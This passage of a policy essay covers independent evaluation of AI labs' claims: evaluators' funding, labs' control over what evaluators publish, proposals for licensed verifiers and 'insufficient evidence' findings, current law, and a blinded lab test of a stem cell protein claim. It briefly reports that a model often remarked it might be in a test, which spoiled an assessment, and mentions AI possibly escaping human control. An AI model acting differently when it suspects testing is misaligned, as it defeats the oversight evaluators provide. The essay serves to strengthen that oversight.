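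In this comparison, Moody's is like the lab, its large shareholders are like the lab's leader, and the companies it rated are like the leader's ventures. The shareholders didn't run Moody's, and the study doesn't show that they asked for anything. Their holdings were public, so the analysts could have known which companies mattered to them. If that knowledge was enough to affect ratings, a chief executive's recusal won't fully protect a lab whose staff know what the chief executive owns.

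### How outside AI evaluators work now

Most outside testing of unreleased models depends on an invitation from the lab. The main evaluators differ in who funds them and how freely they can publish.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, a US nonprofit | Mainly donors, though labs have given it free access and computing credits | By agreement with each lab | Usually publishes its own reports, sometimes after a lab's review |
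| Epoch AI | Grants and commissioned work, some of it for labs | Mostly models already on sale | Needs no consent to publish scores for those models |
| Apollo Research, which tests models for deception | Grants and paid work | Early access by agreement | Publishes some results itself, while others appear in labs' reports |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Early access under voluntary agreements | Publishes some findings and withholds sensitive detail |
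| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Taxpayers | Voluntary agreements, plus any open-weight model | Has published tests of Chinese open-weight models |

None of the five has a general right to inspect a lab's unreleased models, so even the government institutes, which don't need a lab's money, depend on its cooperation.

Evaluators' need for labs' consent to publish has been a persistent problem. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing trade secrets. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential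 information.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic published *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says that a team from the evaluator METR has begun to receive access like an employee's and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't own equity in a company they evaluate. These are improvements, but Anthropic still chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

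METR has found a good way to show how a lab's comments affect METR's work. In May, METR (2026) published two reviews of part of an Anthropic risk report, one of the text it first received and one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make. It listed the differences between the two reviews and recommended that people read the original one.

These evaluators mostly test what models can do and how dangerous they are. None of them seems to regularly check labs' claims about what their models achieved at other companies.

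### Insufficient evidence as a finding

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a November 2026 paper by Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, sets out a system in which labs would pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. An independent verification organization is a licensed group of experts that checks whether an AI system meets stated requirements. One body, inside or outside government, would license these organizations. A separately governed administrator would collect mandatory fees from AI companies, pick an evaluator for each job and pay it. A company could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't pick a replacement.

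The evaluator would record its questions, its methods and the evidence it needs before testing, and justify any later change. Its report would separate the planned tests from anything it explored afterward. Payment would depend on completing agreed stages of work, so the evaluator would earn nothing extra for a favorable result or for finding more faults.

Perhaps the most useful proposal is to let evaluators report a well-supported finding of "insufficient evidence". If an evaluator can only pass or fail a model, a lab can benefit from withholding records that would reveal a problem, because the evaluator then has no grounds to fail the model. With a third option, the evaluator would list the missing records and explain what it couldn't judge without them.

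Evaluators already sometimes decline to give a formal assessment. In early 2026, Apollo Research gave none for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo thought it would need much more work to learn anything useful about how the model behaved outside tests.

A finding of insufficient evidence needs a consequence, because otherwise a lab may be happy to receive it. The lab could be required to publish the finding next to the capability claim it concerns or, for a safety judgment, to treat the model as dangerous until the evaluator has enough evidence.

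AVERI, a research institute led by former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed a scale for how thorough an audit is. Its paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, has 47 co-authors and defines four assurance levels, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The levels range from an audit over a limited period to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. AVERI argues that credible audits need deep, secure access to non-public information.

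Both proposals draw on experience from other fields, but nobody has tested either system as a whole on AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies in their plan don't exist yet.

### What the law requires

No law in the European Union, California or New York requires an outsider to check what a lab says its model achieved at a venture. Their rules on outside evaluation concern severe risks. Laws against misleading investors or customers may apply to the lab's claim, but they don't require anyone to test it first.

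| Place | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| European Union | The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but lets them do it internally. Developers that sign the voluntary code of practice also agree to use qualified outside evaluators, with exceptions. |
| California | Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and describe how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. They don't have to use any. |
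| New York | The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It is similar to California's law and doesn't require an outside audit. |

One exception in the European code applies if the developer looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Another covers models similar to one already shown to be safe. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

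California passed two more laws in September 2026. One creates a license for verification organizations, and the other requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the licensing law doesn't require any developer to hire a licensed organization.

Illinois has gone further by requiring frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits every year from 2028 and publish summaries. The auditors must be financially independent of the developers, but the word "commission" suggests that each developer will still hire its own. That would resemble Gujarat's system before the reform. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments by licensed organizations every six months.

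### A test of Retro's claim

A test of OpenAI and Retro's stem cell claim with coded samples could work as follows.

1. Labs pay into a common fund each year. The fund's administrator chooses a laboratory that has experience reprogramming human cells and no ties to OpenAI, Retro or their competitors.
2. Retro deposits the sequences with a custodian, who publishes a digital fingerprint of the file. Changing even one amino acid would change the fingerprint, so if Retro ever publishes the sequences, anyone can confirm that they are the ones the laboratory tested.
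3. OpenAI specifies the marker and day behind its 50-fold figure. The laboratory then registers its plan publicly. It will measure OpenAI's chosen marker on that day, but its main measure will be the share of cells with the late marker TRA-1-60 on day 25, when the natural factors have had time to work.
4. The custodian has one manufacturer make messenger RNA for four sets of proteins and labels the tubes with random codes. The sets are the natural factors, a set that includes the earlier hybrid SOX2-17, Retro's best combination, and a fluorescent protein that does no reprogramming.
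5. The laboratory treats cells from eight donors, with three cultures per donor for each set, or 96 cultures in all. A machine counts the marked cells using settings from the registered plan, because a scientist may guess which set is which if one works far better.
6. The laboratory deposits its data and analysis, and only then does the custodian reveal the codes.
7. OpenAI and Retro get 30 days to point out errors and ask the laboratory to remove details of the sequences. The laboratory then publishes the results, whatever they are, along with the companies' comments.

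The plan would also have to set how many cells to count. Suppose the natural factors convert 0.1% of cells and the redesigned ones 5%. If the machine counts 10,000 cells from each culture, it will find about 10 marked cells in a culture with the natural factors. Chance could easily make that 4 or 17, so a true 50-fold difference could appear as about 30-fold to 125-fold. Counting 100,000 cells would narrow the range to 42-fold to 62-fold. Differences between donors would add to the uncertainty.

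The laboratory should also decide in advance how it will describe each result.

| Result on day 25 | What the laboratory would report |
|---|---|
| Retro's set is at least 50 times as good as the natural factors | The advantage is as large as OpenAI claimed, and it lasts |
| Retro's set is clearly better than the natural factors, but by less than 50-fold | The proteins work better, but the lasting advantage is smaller |
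| Retro's set is no better than the one with SOX2-17 | No evidence of an advantage over an earlier human design |
| The natural factors convert almost no cells, or the samples arrive damaged | Insufficient evidence |

This would test the proteins but wouldn't measure how much the model contributed. To measure the model's contribution, the custodian could collect SOX2 designs from GPT-4b micro, another protein model and human experts, and send them all to the laboratory in coded tubes. If half of one group's designs were hits and a quarter of another's, the laboratory would need to test about 60 designs from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

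The main test would probably take a few months, since the cells alone need more than three weeks.

### A test of a safety judgment

Suppose a lab decides that a custom biology model for its leader's venture is too weak to need special safeguards. The fund would assign a specialist evaluator, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, without telling it who the customer is or what the lab concluded. Before testing, the evaluator would record which abilities would count as dangerous and how much better the model would have to be than tools anyone can already use.

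The lab would provide the exact version it meant to deliver and a version that didn't refuse requests. The evaluator would test both on harmless proteins that pose the same kind of design problem as dangerous ones. It would then report that the model was above the threshold, that it was below it, or that the evidence was insufficient to tell. The venture would have to wait for this report, and directors with no stake in the venture would make the final decision.

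This test would be weaker than the one for Retro's proteins. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make risk claims that are precise enough to verify. Dangerous biological abilities are probably easier to measure, but evaluators still have to judge how a laboratory exercise relates to a real attack.

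However, evaluators could undergo something like Gujarat's rechecks. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' routine work without telling them which are simulated. A few of the models they test could have a dangerous ability that the organizers had already confirmed, and the administrator would stop assigning work to evaluators who kept missing it.

### Objections

A company may fear that outside testing will expose its trade secrets. In the Retro test, only the custodian and the manufacturer would see the sequences, and both would sign confidentiality agreements. Safety evaluators may need to see more, including how the lab trained the model. Kalkar and colleagues would let them inspect such material in a secure setting that limits copying, and would revoke the license of any evaluator who leaked it. They admit that nobody has established how much protection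 is enough. But a company that can remove anything it calls a secret can also remove unfavorable findings, so someone else should settle disputes over what to remove.

Delay is a more serious problem for models than for proteins. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between releases at leading labs, so a three-month evaluation could end after the lab had replaced the model. Retro's proteins won't change while a laboratory tests them. OpenAI could even have announced them when it did, provided it also gave the date when the outside results were due. A safety review has to come before release, so some delay is unavoidable.

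If an evaluator learned how to make a toxin more harmful, publishing everything would be reckless. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the company, the licensing body and, where necessary, regulators or courts. The public would get a shorter statement of what the evaluator tested, what it concluded and what it couldn't determine. Outside testing also creates more places where something can go wrong. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes incidents in other organizations' computing environments and asks groups that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow stricter security practices.

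There aren't enough good evaluators to test everything. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with the labs' own staff. The shortage is less severe for a claim like Retro's, because many university laboratories can grow stem cells. The fund could also check a random fifth of the claims labs make about their leaders' ventures. A lab that made three exaggerated claims would then have a 49% chance of having at least one of them tested (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49).

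Evaluators have interests of their own. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on AI risk. Evaluators may be too quick to find danger if they have spent their careers warning about AI, or too slow if they hope to work at a lab.

Financial interests are easier to regulate than beliefs. Rules could require evaluators to step aside if they or their close relatives own shares in the company, and could bar their organizations from selling it advice. For a venture's model, the same rules should cover shares in the venture and its competitors. As for beliefs, assigning evaluators at random would at least stop a lab from always choosing one that shares its views.

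Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest in this, because they all work for organizations involved in AI evaluation, a field that would receive more money under their plan.
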